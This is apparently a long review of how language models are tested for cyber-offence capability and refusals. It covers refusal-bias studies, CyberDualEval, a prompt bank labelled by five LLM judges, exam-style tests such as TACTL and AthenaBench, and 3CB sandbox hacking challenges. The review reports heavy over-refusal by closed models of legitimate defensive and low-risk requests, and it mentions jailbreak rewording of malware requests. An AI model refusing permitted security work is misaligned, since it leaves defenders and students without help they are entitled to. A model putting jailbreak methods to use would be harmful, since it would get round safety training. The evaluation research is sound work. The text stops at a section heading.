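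Models that refuse more often can also turn away legitimate requests. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), at the data company Scale AI, measured this in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They collected 2,390 legitimate requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused 30.5% of those that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Part of this difference may come from the tasks, since a student who writes "payload" is more likely to be analysing malware. Models also refused more often when users said they had permission. When the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

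The models in that study also date from 2024, so a rough comparison is possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the students' requests but only 7% of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's neutral prompts, which were based on attack techniques. The studies used different releases of the model, and Campbell and colleagues also counted evasive answers as refusals. Still, there is no sign that refusals distinguished attackers from defenders.

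One response is to judge the answer instead of the user's purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model answered a question about pyrotechnics that read like an engineering exercise, then refused a blunter request for the same figures. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so an unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is. The test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. By this standard, a model can fail by answering an ambiguous request in too much detail. Counting refusals can't detect that failure, so an evaluator has to examine what the answer contains. Few of the Cisco prompts would probably lead to such a failure, because most ask for small steps on well-documented systems.

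Some neutrally worded requests may still deserve a refusal. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the technical substance of a request and ignoring its stated purpose. It applies this to two of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's prompts, which ask how to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. ATT&CK classifies both as the same technique. The experts rated the Windows request as low-risk and quite common among legitimate users, and the Cisco request as medium-risk and quite uncommon. A company could reasonably answer the first and refuse the second without knowing anything about the user. But the experts also saw negligible defensive benefit in both, so the strictest of the paper's example policies would refuse both. The ratings make the choice explicit,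 but the company still has to decide how much risk to accept.

### Ambiguous requests on newer models

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) later studied ambiguous requests on newer models in *OpenSafeIntent*, using their own prompts. They extended the idea of pairing to three versions of each task: benign, ambiguous and malicious. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 tasks from seven areas of harm, one of them cybercrime. A judge model rated every answer for safety and helpfulness, so a model could fail on an ambiguous request even though the request stated no harmful purpose.

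Models often stayed safe on one version of a task and not on another. On ambiguous requests, they lost points mainly for unsafe answers and much less for unhelpful ones. Keeping an answer general didn't reliably make it safe. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered it concretely. The ranking needs some caution because GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and these two models came first and joint second for helpfulness within safe limits.

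The most recent evidence on cyber-offence comes from *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), which gave ten models 430 vulnerable programs and asked, in separate sessions, for an explanation of the flaw, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and a working attack. *CyberDualEval* treated every explanation as safe and every working attack as risky. Three security experts sorted the proofs of concept into safe and risky by how much work an attacker would still have to do.

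Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through a provider's service, refused every risky request. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were among them. But these five also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests, including all 157 lower-risk proofs of concept. Their behaviour was close to a rule of explaining flaws and refusing everything else. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests. These results also depend on how the experts separated safe requests from risky ones, and in about one in six comparisons two experts disagreed on whether a proof of concept was safe.

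Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5% came from the providers' filters or from a switch to another model. A compliance rate for such a service therefore mostly measures the misuse classifier around the model. The Cisco study already had a small version of this problem, since it counted requests blocked by Google's safety filter as refusals by Gemini.

A stated purpose can still make a current model more or less willing to help. Saebo and colleagues also added background stories to 50 of the tasks for five models. Three models hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8% when the user claimed to be working on an assignment. With the same story, Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of safe requests it helped with fell from 53.4% to 37.0%.

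This evidence doesn't establish how current models treat the everyday questions in the Cisco test, because a request to write an attack on a known flaw looks much more suspicious than a request to list accounts. In the small Inspect Evals run of April 2026, models still differed widely in how often they refused CyberSecEval's chat requests.

### From a capability score to an estimate of risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue more broadly that a capability score is not an estimate of risk. A conventional risk assessment identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and works out the consequences. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. It doesn't measure whether attackers have any reason to switch to the tool or how much damage would follow.

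Lukošiūtė and Swanda estimate a tool's adoption by asking whether it cuts an attacker's costs, allows attacks on many targets at once, works for people with little skill and helps evade defences. They estimate its impact by asking how capable and destructive its likely users are, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it increases the number of attackers.

Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. Language models write convincing emails cheaply, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing from 2022 to 2023. An industry group saw a sharp fall in 2023 and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably never what held phishers back. This is plausible, but the number of complaints doesn't show who or what wrote the emails, or whether better ones deceived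 more people. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also mention slow adoption as another explanation.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda apply the same questions to chatbots as assistants for attackers and rate the risk as moderate, despite compliance of about 90% and accuracy of about 50%. They judge that this help speeds up known techniques a little but doesn't allow attacks on a much larger scale, and that a complete novice still couldn't carry out an attack from start to finish. The compliance and accuracy figures are measurements, but the rest is the judgement of two people, without numbers or a stated way to test it. They recommend evidence that would help, such as cost estimates and comparisons with what attackers can already do without AI.

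They also say their verdict could change if an open-weight model without safety training scored much higher on their test. In late 2026, the three open-weight models in *CyberDualEval* rarely refused, and they succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that Saebo and colleagues could check automatically. *CyberDualEval* is a different and probably harder test, and these models may well have had some safety training, but the results are still reason enough to reconsider the January 2025 verdict of moderate risk.

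The paper also discusses the case for testing broadly anyway, which is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so a wide range of tests can give early warning, even of misuse that looks unattractive now. Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that their own list of factors is incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities, especially if they are also to build defences. They cite research on adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them, as a cautionary case. The field had produced thousands of papers over a decade, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using its sophisticated methods to cause harm in a working system.

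AI agents are a harder case for Lukošiūtė and Swanda's approach. In January 2025, they described agents as often requiring custom software and great skill to build, and they expected more attackers to adopt agents if that changed. The attackers in the two Claude Code campaigns listed under Account Discovery used a ready-made product. An evaluator who had skipped agents in 2025 because few attackers could build one would have had no earlier scores for comparison when those campaigns came to light.

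## A prompt bank relabelled by five language models

A request about an ATT&CK technique can be for code or for knowledge. For Account Discovery, one user might want a script that lists every account on a network, and another might want to know how intruders find accounts. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, argue that most tests of whether models refuse malicious requests mix the two kinds. In May 2026, they took 3,133 prompts from four public test sets, had five language models label each one as code or knowledge, and released 1,942 of them.

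They separate the two because malicious code is ready to run, while a person still has to apply an explanation. They also warn that models which refuse to explain attacks can hold back teaching, research and defence.

### How one refusal rate hides two

Suppose model A refuses 90% of requests for malicious code and 30% of requests for knowledge, and model B does the reverse. On a test set with equal numbers of each, both models refuse 60%. This overall rate does not show that the requests A answers are mostly for explanations of attacks, while those B answers are mostly for malware.

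The result also depends on the mix of prompts. The last two columns show what the same models would score on a set of only code requests, like RMCBench, and on one with 38% code requests, like the part of CySecBench that Young and Moody labelled.

| Model | Refuses code | Refuses knowledge | Score, half code | Score, all code | Score, 38% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 53% |
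| B | 30% | 90% | 60% | 30% | 67% |

A looks three times as cautious as B on the first of these sets and less cautious than B on the second.

### Where the prompts came from

To build *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub and found 392 popular projects related to malicious software. ChatGPT-3.5 summarised what the code did, and two of the researchers checked the summaries. Of the benchmark's 473 prompts, 282 describe a program in words. The other 191 supply malicious code and ask the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language.

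In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 320 requests for malicious code by hand for MalwareBench. They then reworded each request using eleven jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safety training, to produce 3,520 prompts. Young and Moody used only the 320 originals, because a jailbreak can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to whether the request is for code.

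Young and Moody, in their review of thirteen prompt sets, describe how language models wrote CySecBench. OpenAI's o1-mini produced 657 malicious terms, grouped under ten types of attack, and GPT-3.5 wrote prompts around them. Two more OpenAI models sorted and rephrased the results, leaving 12,662 prompts.

The ten types are CySecBench's own, not MITRE's tactics. The bank keeps each source's category names, so it lists 138 CySecBench prompts under "Network Attacks" and 75 RMCBench prompts under "Network attacks", as if these were different categories.

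The fourth source, AdvBench, has 520 short requests about many kinds of harm, including fraud, weapons and disinformation as well as malware.

### Three votes out of five

Young and Moody first reduced CySecBench to 1,820 prompts. Their methods section describes a program that kept prompts phrased as orders to write, develop or create something. The results section instead attributes the reduction to merging prompts that paraphrased one another.

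The five judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next. They all received the same instructions with eight worked examples, and replied with one word, either "code" for a request for software that runs or "knowledge" for a request for information, plans or step-by-step instructions in ordinary language. Three matching votes decided the label.

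In a trial, Young and Moody also offered the judges the labels "mixed" and "unclear", but dropped both because the judges agreed less often with them available. Some of the later agreement may therefore exist only because the judges could not mark a prompt as borderline.

| Source | Prompts labelled | Code | Knowledge | Code, released | Knowledge, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | 473 | 0 | 473 | 0 |
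| MalwareBench | 320 | 320 | 0 | 320 | 0 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 695 | 1,125 | 632 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 130 | 390 | 129 | 388 |
| Total | 3,133 | 1,618 | 1,515 | 1,554 | 388 |

The main finding is in the CySecBench row, where 62% of the prompts were requests for knowledge even after a filter meant to select requests for code. An evaluator who used these 1,820 prompts to measure how often a model refuses to write malicious code would mostly have measured how often it refuses to provide knowledge.

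Young and Moody report that every prompt received three matching votes, but their own breakdown shows that some received only two. These were among the 98 prompts on which two judges failed to return a usable label. *Code as a Weapon*, a follow-up later that month (Young and Moody, 2026), counts all 98 as ambiguous. They are only 3% of the total, so the mistake hardly affects the CySecBench finding.

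### Fleiss' kappa

If nearly every prompt in a set asks for code, judges who always answer "code" will agree almost perfectly without reading anything. Fleiss' kappa allows for this by comparing the agreement observed with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Five judges form ten pairs. For each prompt, $P_i$ is the share of pairs that agree, and $\bar{P}$ is its average over all prompts. With $a$ votes for code, $b$ for knowledge and $n = 5$ judges,

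$$P_i = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

This gives 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for a split of four to one and 0.4 for three to two. The chance term is $P_e = p_c^2 + p_k^2$, where $p_c$ and $p_k$ are the shares of all votes that went to code and to knowledge.

Take ten prompts. Four get five votes for code, four get five votes for knowledge, one splits four to one for code and one splits four to one for knowledge. Then $\bar{P} = (8 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.6)/10 = 0.92$. Half of the 50 votes are for code, so $P_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and

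$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.84$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Young and Moody report a kappa of 0.876 for the prompt bank, with a 95% interval from 0.862 to 0.888. On a widely used scale, anything above 0.8 counts as "almost perfect" agreement. All five judges agreed on 2,170 of the 3,133 prompts, or 69.3%.

The kappa covers only the 2,488 prompts on which every judge returned a usable label. The remaining fifth may not be a random sample. In the follow-up, which used a different panel, a provider's content filter blocked one judge on 123 prompts, 115 of them from AdvBench.

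The pooled figure also hides large differences between the sources. Kappa was 0.942 for AdvBench but 0.775 for CySecBench, where the two kinds of request are hardest to tell apart. For RMCBench it was −0.001, although the majority label was code for every prompt. The formula has a known weakness when nearly all the labels are the same. If nine of ten prompts get five votes for code and the tenth gets four, 96% of vote pairs agree, but $P_e$ is 0.961 and kappa is −0.02. For such sets, the follow-up recommends reporting the raw agreement alongside kappa or instead of it.

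### Why agreement is not accuracy

No person labelled any of the prompts for comparison. The models labelled requests rather than answers, but their labels need checking against human judgement as much as the verdicts of CyberSecEval's judge did.

Kappa can't replace that check, because judges can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose each of the five judges mislabels 5% of the prompts. If their errors are independent, three or more judges will be wrong on about 0.1% of prompts, or roughly 4 out of 3,133. If all five make exactly the same errors, the majority will be wrong on 157 prompts, but kappa will be 1 because the judges never disagree.

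Young and Moody chose judges from different companies to make shared errors less likely. They also cite earlier research in which GPT-4's safety ratings of conversations were about as close to the reference ratings as a typical person's. But that was a different task, and they acknowledge that nobody has compared these judges with people on this one.

The follow-up enlarged the bank to 6,675 prompts from eight sources and used a new panel, with a kappa of 0.767. On the original 3,133 prompts, the new panel gave the same label as the old one 94.45% of the time. It also divided the CySecBench prompts almost identically, into 702 for code and 1,118 for knowledge, which is some evidence that the CySecBench finding doesn't depend on the particular set of judges.

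Young and Moody write that the two panels have no judge in common, but Qwen3-Coder-Next is on both lists. Both panels also received the same instructions and the same eight examples, so a flaw in either could have affected both sets of labels.

Most of the labels are probably right, because it is usually easy to see whether someone is asking for a program. Labels are doubtful for prompts such as one that asks for a "method" of disguising what a program does. The second panel labelled that prompt as knowledge by three votes to two, and a human reader could defend either answer. Young and Moody plan to have people label between 100 and 300 prompts, which should show how common such cases are.

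### The label describes the form of a request

The judges labelled each prompt by the form of answer it requests, not by whether the answer would do harm. A request for a script that backs up a server would count as code under their instructions. The assumption that the prompts are malicious rests on the bank's sources.

This assumption fails for part of the enlarged bank. Scam2Prompt, one of the added sources, consists of ordinary-looking programming requests that have led models to insert links to scam websites into their code. The second panel labelled 971 of these as code, a fifth of all code prompts in the enlarged bank. A good answer to such a request is working code without the scam link, so counting refusals as the safe result makes little sense.

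Refusal rates can vary widely even among clearly malicious code requests. The models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2024 refused 61% of RMCBench's plain requests that used terms such as "virus", but 28% of those that described the program's behaviour instead. They refused only 7% of requests to translate malicious code. Newer models may behave differently, but a single refusal rate for all code requests can still combine very different rates.

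Code is also not always more useful to an attacker than knowledge. RMCBench's malware was already on GitHub, in projects that at least 200 users had bookmarked, so a model that writes something similar may add little. Detailed instructions for a poorly documented attack could help more, and the judges would label a request for them as knowledge. Young and Moody also note that a knowledge request can turn into a request for code in a longer conversation.

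Unlike CyberSecEval 2, the bank has no harmless requests, so testers can't use it to identify a model that refuses every question about security. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused 43.8% of the defenders' requests about hardening their systems against attack, the highest rate for any task.

### Whether real models treat the two differently

Young and Moody have tested the distinction on 13 models specialised in programming, but in May 2026 they described that study as unpublished. According to a one-sentence summary in their review, the models refused nearly all the knowledge requests and fewer of the code requests, with a gap of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. The summary is garbled where it describes the code requests, but this is evidently what it means.

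If the result holds up, it is worrying, because these models would be most willing to give the kind of help that an attacker can use with the least work. But all 388 released knowledge prompts come from AdvBench, a 2023 set with many requests unrelated to computing. According to the same review, AdvBench's creators found that models with safety training already refused its plain prompts almost every time. The models may therefore have refused the knowledge requests because they were familiar and blatantly harmful, not because they asked for an explanation.

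Comparing AdvBench's 388 knowledge prompts with its 129 code prompts would remove part of this problem, and Young and Moody designed the bank to allow it. But the two sets would still differ in subject. With 129 code prompts, the margin of error on a refusal rate near 50% is also large, at about 9 percentage points.

An independent experiment in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) also found that the form of an answer matters, though it didn't measure refusals. It used a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, to score older models' replies to harmful questions. On every topic, replies in pseudocode, an outline written like a program, scored lower than replies in ordinary text. The experiment treated a low score as a sign of harm, but a reward model may also give a low score to an answer that is merely confusing.

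The CySecBench prompts would allow a better comparison, because the 695 code requests and 1,125 knowledge requests came from the same process and cover the same ten types of attack. An evaluator could compare refusal rates for code and knowledge requests within each type, and any gap would be much easier to attribute to the form of the request. Young and Moody left all the knowledge requests out of the first release, but the enlarged bank includes nearly all of them.

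## OCCULT and exam-style questions about attack techniques

A test can measure what a model knows without measuring whether it is willing to help. Exam questions are the easiest way to do this, and the catalogues supply the subject matter and usually the answers. MITRE wrote such an exam as part of OCCULT, a framework for testing what AI systems could contribute to offensive cyber operations (planned attacks on a target's networks). Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) reported in *OCCULT* that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, was the first model to answer over 90% of the exam's questions correctly. Newer models have since overtaken it.

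Kouremetis and colleagues present this result as part of a significant increase in the risk that attackers will use AI to operate on a larger scale. The score supports only the narrower claim that the model knew a lot about one set of attack techniques.

### Three dimensions and three tests

OCCULT classifies each test by the area of offensive operations it covers, the role the model plays and how much reasoning the task requires. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* lists three roles. A knowledge assistant answers a human attacker's questions, a co-orchestration agent works alongside attack software, and an autonomous operator acts alone.

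*What Lies Beneath the Surface*, a conference talk by Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024), describes three tests the team built to try out the OCCULT framework. One is an exam, the Threat Actor Competency Test for LLMs (TACTL).

Another test compares the model with BloodHound, a tool that maps the accounts, groups and permissions in a company's Windows network and finds routes an attacker could take. A program generates a random network directory, and the model answers 12 of BloodHound's standard queries from the raw data. The score depends on how much its answers overlap with BloodHound's. No model can have read the answers beforehand, because the directory is new.

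In CyberLayer, a simulated network, the model chooses from more than 60 actions based on real tools. One scenario requires the model to move from one machine to another, and the team counts the actions it needs.

The result of over 90% comes from TACTL, which its builders rated in the talk as low on reasoning, with the model as a knowledge assistant. They rated CyberLayer as medium on reasoning, with the model in the co-orchestration role.

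### How TACTL varies its questions

A specialist in red teaming (attacking an organisation with its consent to test its defences) wrote TACTL's questions, and the answer key depends on that person's judgement. The questions follow a scenario, and in the one presented in 2024 an attacker tries to take over a company's Windows domain. It covers 46 techniques and all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. For the 2025 paper, Cyber Security News reports 30 questions on 44 techniques and mentions a longer version with 183 questions.

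A question on Account Discovery in this style might give the reader an ordinary employee's login on a fictional company's network and ask which of several tools would list the administrators. Each time the test runs, a program fills in new details, such as usernames and network addresses. Kouremetis and colleagues do this to prevent memorisation and produce more questions.

Changing the names stops a model from succeeding just by recalling the exact text of a question. But the right tool for listing administrators is the same whatever the employee is called, so a model that has read about the tool can still answer correctly. As with CyberSecEval's recombined fragments, the extra questions add little evidence, since 30 questions with ten sets of names still test only 30 pieces of knowledge. A more demanding variation would change the circumstances so that the correct answer changes, for instance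 by removing the usual tool from the machine.

According to Cyber Security News, DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered all 30 questions on the shorter version and 168 of the 183 on the longer one (91.8%). OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 156 of the 183 correctly (85.2%). The margin of error on DeepSeek-R1's longer-version score is about 4 percentage points, so its lead over GPT-4o is only weak evidence that it knows more. Its perfect score on 30 questions shows only that its true rate is probably above 90%.

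Results for individual techniques are even less reliable, because 30 questions leave about one for each technique. In 2024, the models averaged 70% and did badly on Brute Force (guessing passwords). Cyber Security News reports that one form of it was still among the hardest topics a year later. The 46 techniques are also only about 7% of the 691 techniques and sub-techniques in version 18 of ATT&CK.

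### Questions that GPT-4 wrote and checked

*SecEval*, a test set from 2023, used GPT-4 instead of a specialist to write multiple-choice questions about short passages from security textbooks, official documentation and public catalogues. The ATT&CK questions are based on individual techniques. The CWE questions are based on the 25 most common types of weakness and 175 others chosen at random.

GPT-4 then revised or discarded questions that were too simple or made no sense without the source. To check the answers, it answered each question again using the source text, and the builders dropped any question where the two answers differed. This left 2,126 questions.

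The answer key therefore depends on GPT-4 giving consistent answers. This is fairly reliable for a plain fact in an open text, but GPT-4 can misread the same sentence twice. The check also removes questions that GPT-4 answers inconsistently, which may favour related models. GPT-4 Turbo came first in December 2023 with 79.1%, 17 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and would probably have led without any such advantage.

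A later test gives some idea of how often machine-written questions are flawed. For the knowledge part of *AthenaBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write 3,879 questions from ATT&CK, CWE, CAPEC and other sources. GPT-5 and a Gemini Pro model then answered them, and people inspected every question that either model got wrong. They removed 279 questions and corrected 126, together about one in ten of the total. They did not inspect the questions on which both models matched the key, so any errors remain where both models gave the same wrong answer as the key.

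### Assigning a text to a catalogue entry

Security analysts who study attackers often have to decide which catalogue entry a text describes. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) tests models on this work, and also includes ordinary multiple-choice questions. In one task, the model reads the description in a CVE record and names the CWE weakness behind it. In another, it reads about an attack and lists the ATT&CK techniques involved.

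The key for the CVE task is the CWE label on the public record, and any other answer counts as wrong. GPT-4 got 72.0% right. Lists of techniques need a different score because they can be partly correct. CTIBench uses F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.64, where 1 would mean that it named every technique and nothing else.

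Some of the answer keys are doubtful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench*, a collection of five models' answers to each question, includes a question about a vulnerability that let a remote user into a device with an existing SSH key, a type of login credential. The CVE record labels this an insecure default setting. None of the five models gave that answer, and two chose hard-coded credentials, which also fits the short description.

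Another question asks for the identifier of the technique System Information Discovery. The correct option is T1426, its identifier in the part of ATT&CK for mobile devices, but the question doesn't mention mobile devices. Its identifier in the Enterprise part, T1082, isn't among the options. All five models got the question wrong, and a human expert on company networks might well have too. Alam and colleagues found that the larger models tend to make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. The models may share a misconception, but a flawed question would produce the same pattern.

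*CTI2TTP* (2026) has a better answer key, based on expert readings of 150 full reports on real attack campaigns, none of them derived from ATT&CK. The experts labelled the techniques independently, and disagreements were settled using ATT&CK's official descriptions. Even so, 66 of the 125 techniques appear fewer than five times, so a model's score on any one of these is mostly noise.

### Why public catalogues cause contamination

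Keeping the test questions out of a model's training data doesn't prevent contamination, because the catalogues are public and the training data probably includes the entries that supplied both the questions and their answers.

The effect can be large when a developer deliberately trains on the catalogues. Levi and colleagues, at IBM, trained models with 4 to 20 billion parameters on an enriched version of their catalogue-based examples, then tested them on benchmarks including CTIBench and SecEval. On tasks that link vulnerabilities and bug reports to weaknesses, their largest model came first and their 4-billion-parameter model second, both ahead of OpenAI's o1. This is a reasonable way to build a tool for defenders, but an evaluator of misuse risk would be wrong to conclude that the 4-billion-parameter model is a more capable assistant for attackers than o1.

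Whether contamination matters depends on how the score is used. An attacker who asks a chatbot about a technique gets the same answer whether the model memorised the entry or worked it out, though a memorised answer offers little uplift because the attacker could have read the entry. Contamination is a serious fault when an evaluator uses the score to predict how the model will handle a situation that no entry describes.

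### Tests that try to separate recall from reasoning

AthenaBench makes recall less useful in two ways. Its technique questions are short attack stories that GPT-5 wrote from ATT&CK entries without the official wording, and the tested model must give the technique's number. Its weakness questions use only CVE records published between January and July 2025, which most of the tested models could not have seen in training. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

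| Model | Knowledge questions, five options | Technique from a reworded story | Weakness from a 2025 CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.0 | 76.0 | 71.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1 | 76.2 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.9 | 31.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4 | 78.7 | 35.8 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.7 | 5.6 | 45.4 |

On the knowledge questions, only 17 points separate GPT-5 from Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. On the reworded stories, the gap is 70 points. Lucky guesses explain little of this. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest among $m$ options, its score $s$ is $k + (1-k)/m$, so

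$$k = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

With five options, Qwen3-4B's 74.7% corresponds to knowing about 68% of the answers, and GPT-5's 92.0% to 90%.

The difference between the columns may partly reflect the answer format, so it still can't be read as the difference between recall and reasoning. The multiple-choice questions only require the model to pick the right answer, while the stories require it to produce a number such as T1087. A model that correctly identifies Account Discovery but gives the wrong number scores zero. An evaluator could measure how much this matters by also accepting the technique's name.

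GPT-5's errors probably don't come mainly from forgotten numbers. When Alam and colleagues let it search the web, where it could look the numbers up, its score on the stories rose only from 76.0% to 79.6%. With 500 stories, a rise that small could be chance. Many of the remaining errors may come from misjudgements or from stories that fit more than one technique.

Search helped much more on a task in which the model recommends mitigations for an attack, raising GPT-5's F1 from 32.6% to 51.9%. Alam and colleagues treat this as a test of reasoning, but it also depends heavily on recalling MITRE's own list. In one example, an intruder plugs a remote-control device into a computer. GPT-5 sensibly suggested isolating such devices from the network, but the only correct answers in the key are restrictions on connecting hardware. Under the published instructions, the model must name exactly four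 mitigations. If MITRE lists only one, a model that names it along with three others gets an F1 of 40%.

The new CVE records give a cleaner check on memorisation. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B scored 72.0% and 65.9% on CTIBench's version of the task, and each scored about 9 points lower on the 2025 records. Memorisation may explain part of the drop, but Alam and colleagues also removed duplicates and very short descriptions, which may have made the new set harder.

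New records can also describe familiar problems. One of AthenaBench's printed examples says that a website plug-in is "vulnerable to Cross-Site Request Forgery", and the correct answer is the CWE entry of that name, so the model only has to recall the entry's number. The date filter on techniques is even weaker, because it also accepts old entries that MITRE has edited since January 2024. The answer to one printed example, a technique for disabling security tools, had been in ATT&CK since 2020.

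### What a knowledge score is good for

Exam questions take far less time to build than hands-on sandbox tasks, each of which usually covers only a few techniques. People spent 772 hours reviewing and correcting GPT-4 Turbo's drafts of the 11,050 questions in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025), or about four minutes per question. At that rate, a builder can cover hundreds of techniques, and a computer can then mark each new model within hours under the same conditions.

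A good score, corrected for guessing, also gives a lower bound on what a model knows. Models can do better when people use them with web search. On another AthenaBench task, which asks who was behind an attack, search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 39% to 63%.

Some evidence suggests that this knowledge contributes to practical performance. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* found gaps in what models knew about specialised tools and commands, and filling such gaps corrected up to 84% of their wrong answers on practical security tasks. However, answering a practical question is easier than breaking into a network.

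The main objection to these questions is that knowledge alone is not enough for an attack. An intruder also has to notice when a step has failed, find out why and try something else. In 2024, OpenAI and SEI, a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, were already warning that factual recall was not a good enough measure. SEI mentioned an early study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well on a common exam for penetration testers, who attack systems with permission.

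Later results support this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested models in five simulated networks that required them to chain several steps together. Every model scored 0% unless it received hints, although OpenAI rated four of the networks as easy. This was six months after DeepSeek-R1's result on TACTL. The two studies used different models and techniques, so they can't establish how exam scores correlate with performance in a network, but they do show that in 2025 some models did well on exams while others failed completely in networks. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites a similar finding from CAIBench, a collection of security tests, where success on isolated tasks did not reliably predict success in a whole operation.

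Practical ability has since improved. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents available in April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely accessible, even to people without expertise. Their research institute, RAND, had earlier found no statistically significant uplift from AI, and participants had almost never solved the harder tasks. Better models may not be the only reason for the change, because the earlier result was for people using AI tools and the later one was for agents doing the work. TACTL scores had little room to rise with this improvement, since the best was already above 90% in early 2025.

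Other question sets are also saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish good models from better ones. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) found in *CyberCertBench* that models had perfect or nearly perfect scores on two general sets of security questions. They also made harder versions of their own sets, which consist of questions from professional certification exams, by removing every question that at least two of three small models could answer. This removed about half of the questions.

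Models still struggled with specialised details. The best model scored 62.4% on questions about configuring products from Fortinet, a firewall maker, below the 80% pass mark that Keppler and colleagues use. The questions came from public websites that collect exam material, so the low scores show that models don't reliably learn everything that is online. Such details probably matter to an attacker facing a particular product, but a test built only from ATT&CK will rarely cover them, because ATT&CK mostly describes techniques in general terms.

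## 3CB and Google DeepMind's framework: hands-on tasks and uplift

The Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB) gives a model a computer terminal and 15 small hacking tasks, each based on an ATT&CK technique. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also uses hands-on tasks, but they focus on the parts of an attack that require the most resources from attackers. The model works alone in both, so measuring uplift takes separate trials with human participants.

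### From technique to sandbox

In *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024) started from version 15.1 of ATT&CK, which had 202 Enterprise techniques and 435 sub-techniques. They wanted at least one challenge for each tactic and wrote 15 new ones, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. They describe the set as a sample of the skills in ATT&CK but give no rule for choosing among the techniques within a tactic.

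A challenge consists of a goal, a limit on the number of turns, and a practice network made up of one or more containers. The model types commands into a simulated terminal and reads the output. It has to find a flag (a secret string), and a program checks whether it has succeeded, so the score doesn't depend on a judge model. The software resets the network after every run so that one attempt can't benefit from the traces of another.

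One challenge, in which the model has to find every user of a machine, including one with a deleted account, closely resembles the sandbox task for Account Discovery. In the Exfiltration challenge, the flag is the hash of a large file, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The model has to download the file over a slow connection to get the flag. In the Impact challenge, a hidden service releases the flag once the model has altered a website as requested.

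A flag shows that the model reached the goal but not how it did so. Anurin and colleagues deliberately leave the method open, which is realistic, but a model that finds a shortcut may get credit for a technique it never used. Some challenges also leave out the hard part. In the phishing challenge, the simulated victim visits every link it receives by email, so the model doesn't have to persuade anyone.

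According to the paper, the 15 challenges cover all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time, but its own list covers only 13. Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion have two challenges each, and Resource Development has none. One of the Defense Evasion challenges, in which the model signs a program with a key it has created, is labelled elsewhere in the paper as T1587, which ATT&CK files under Resource Development. The claim may therefore be right and the list wrong, but scores by tactic will differ depending on which is used.

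### How the setup changed the results

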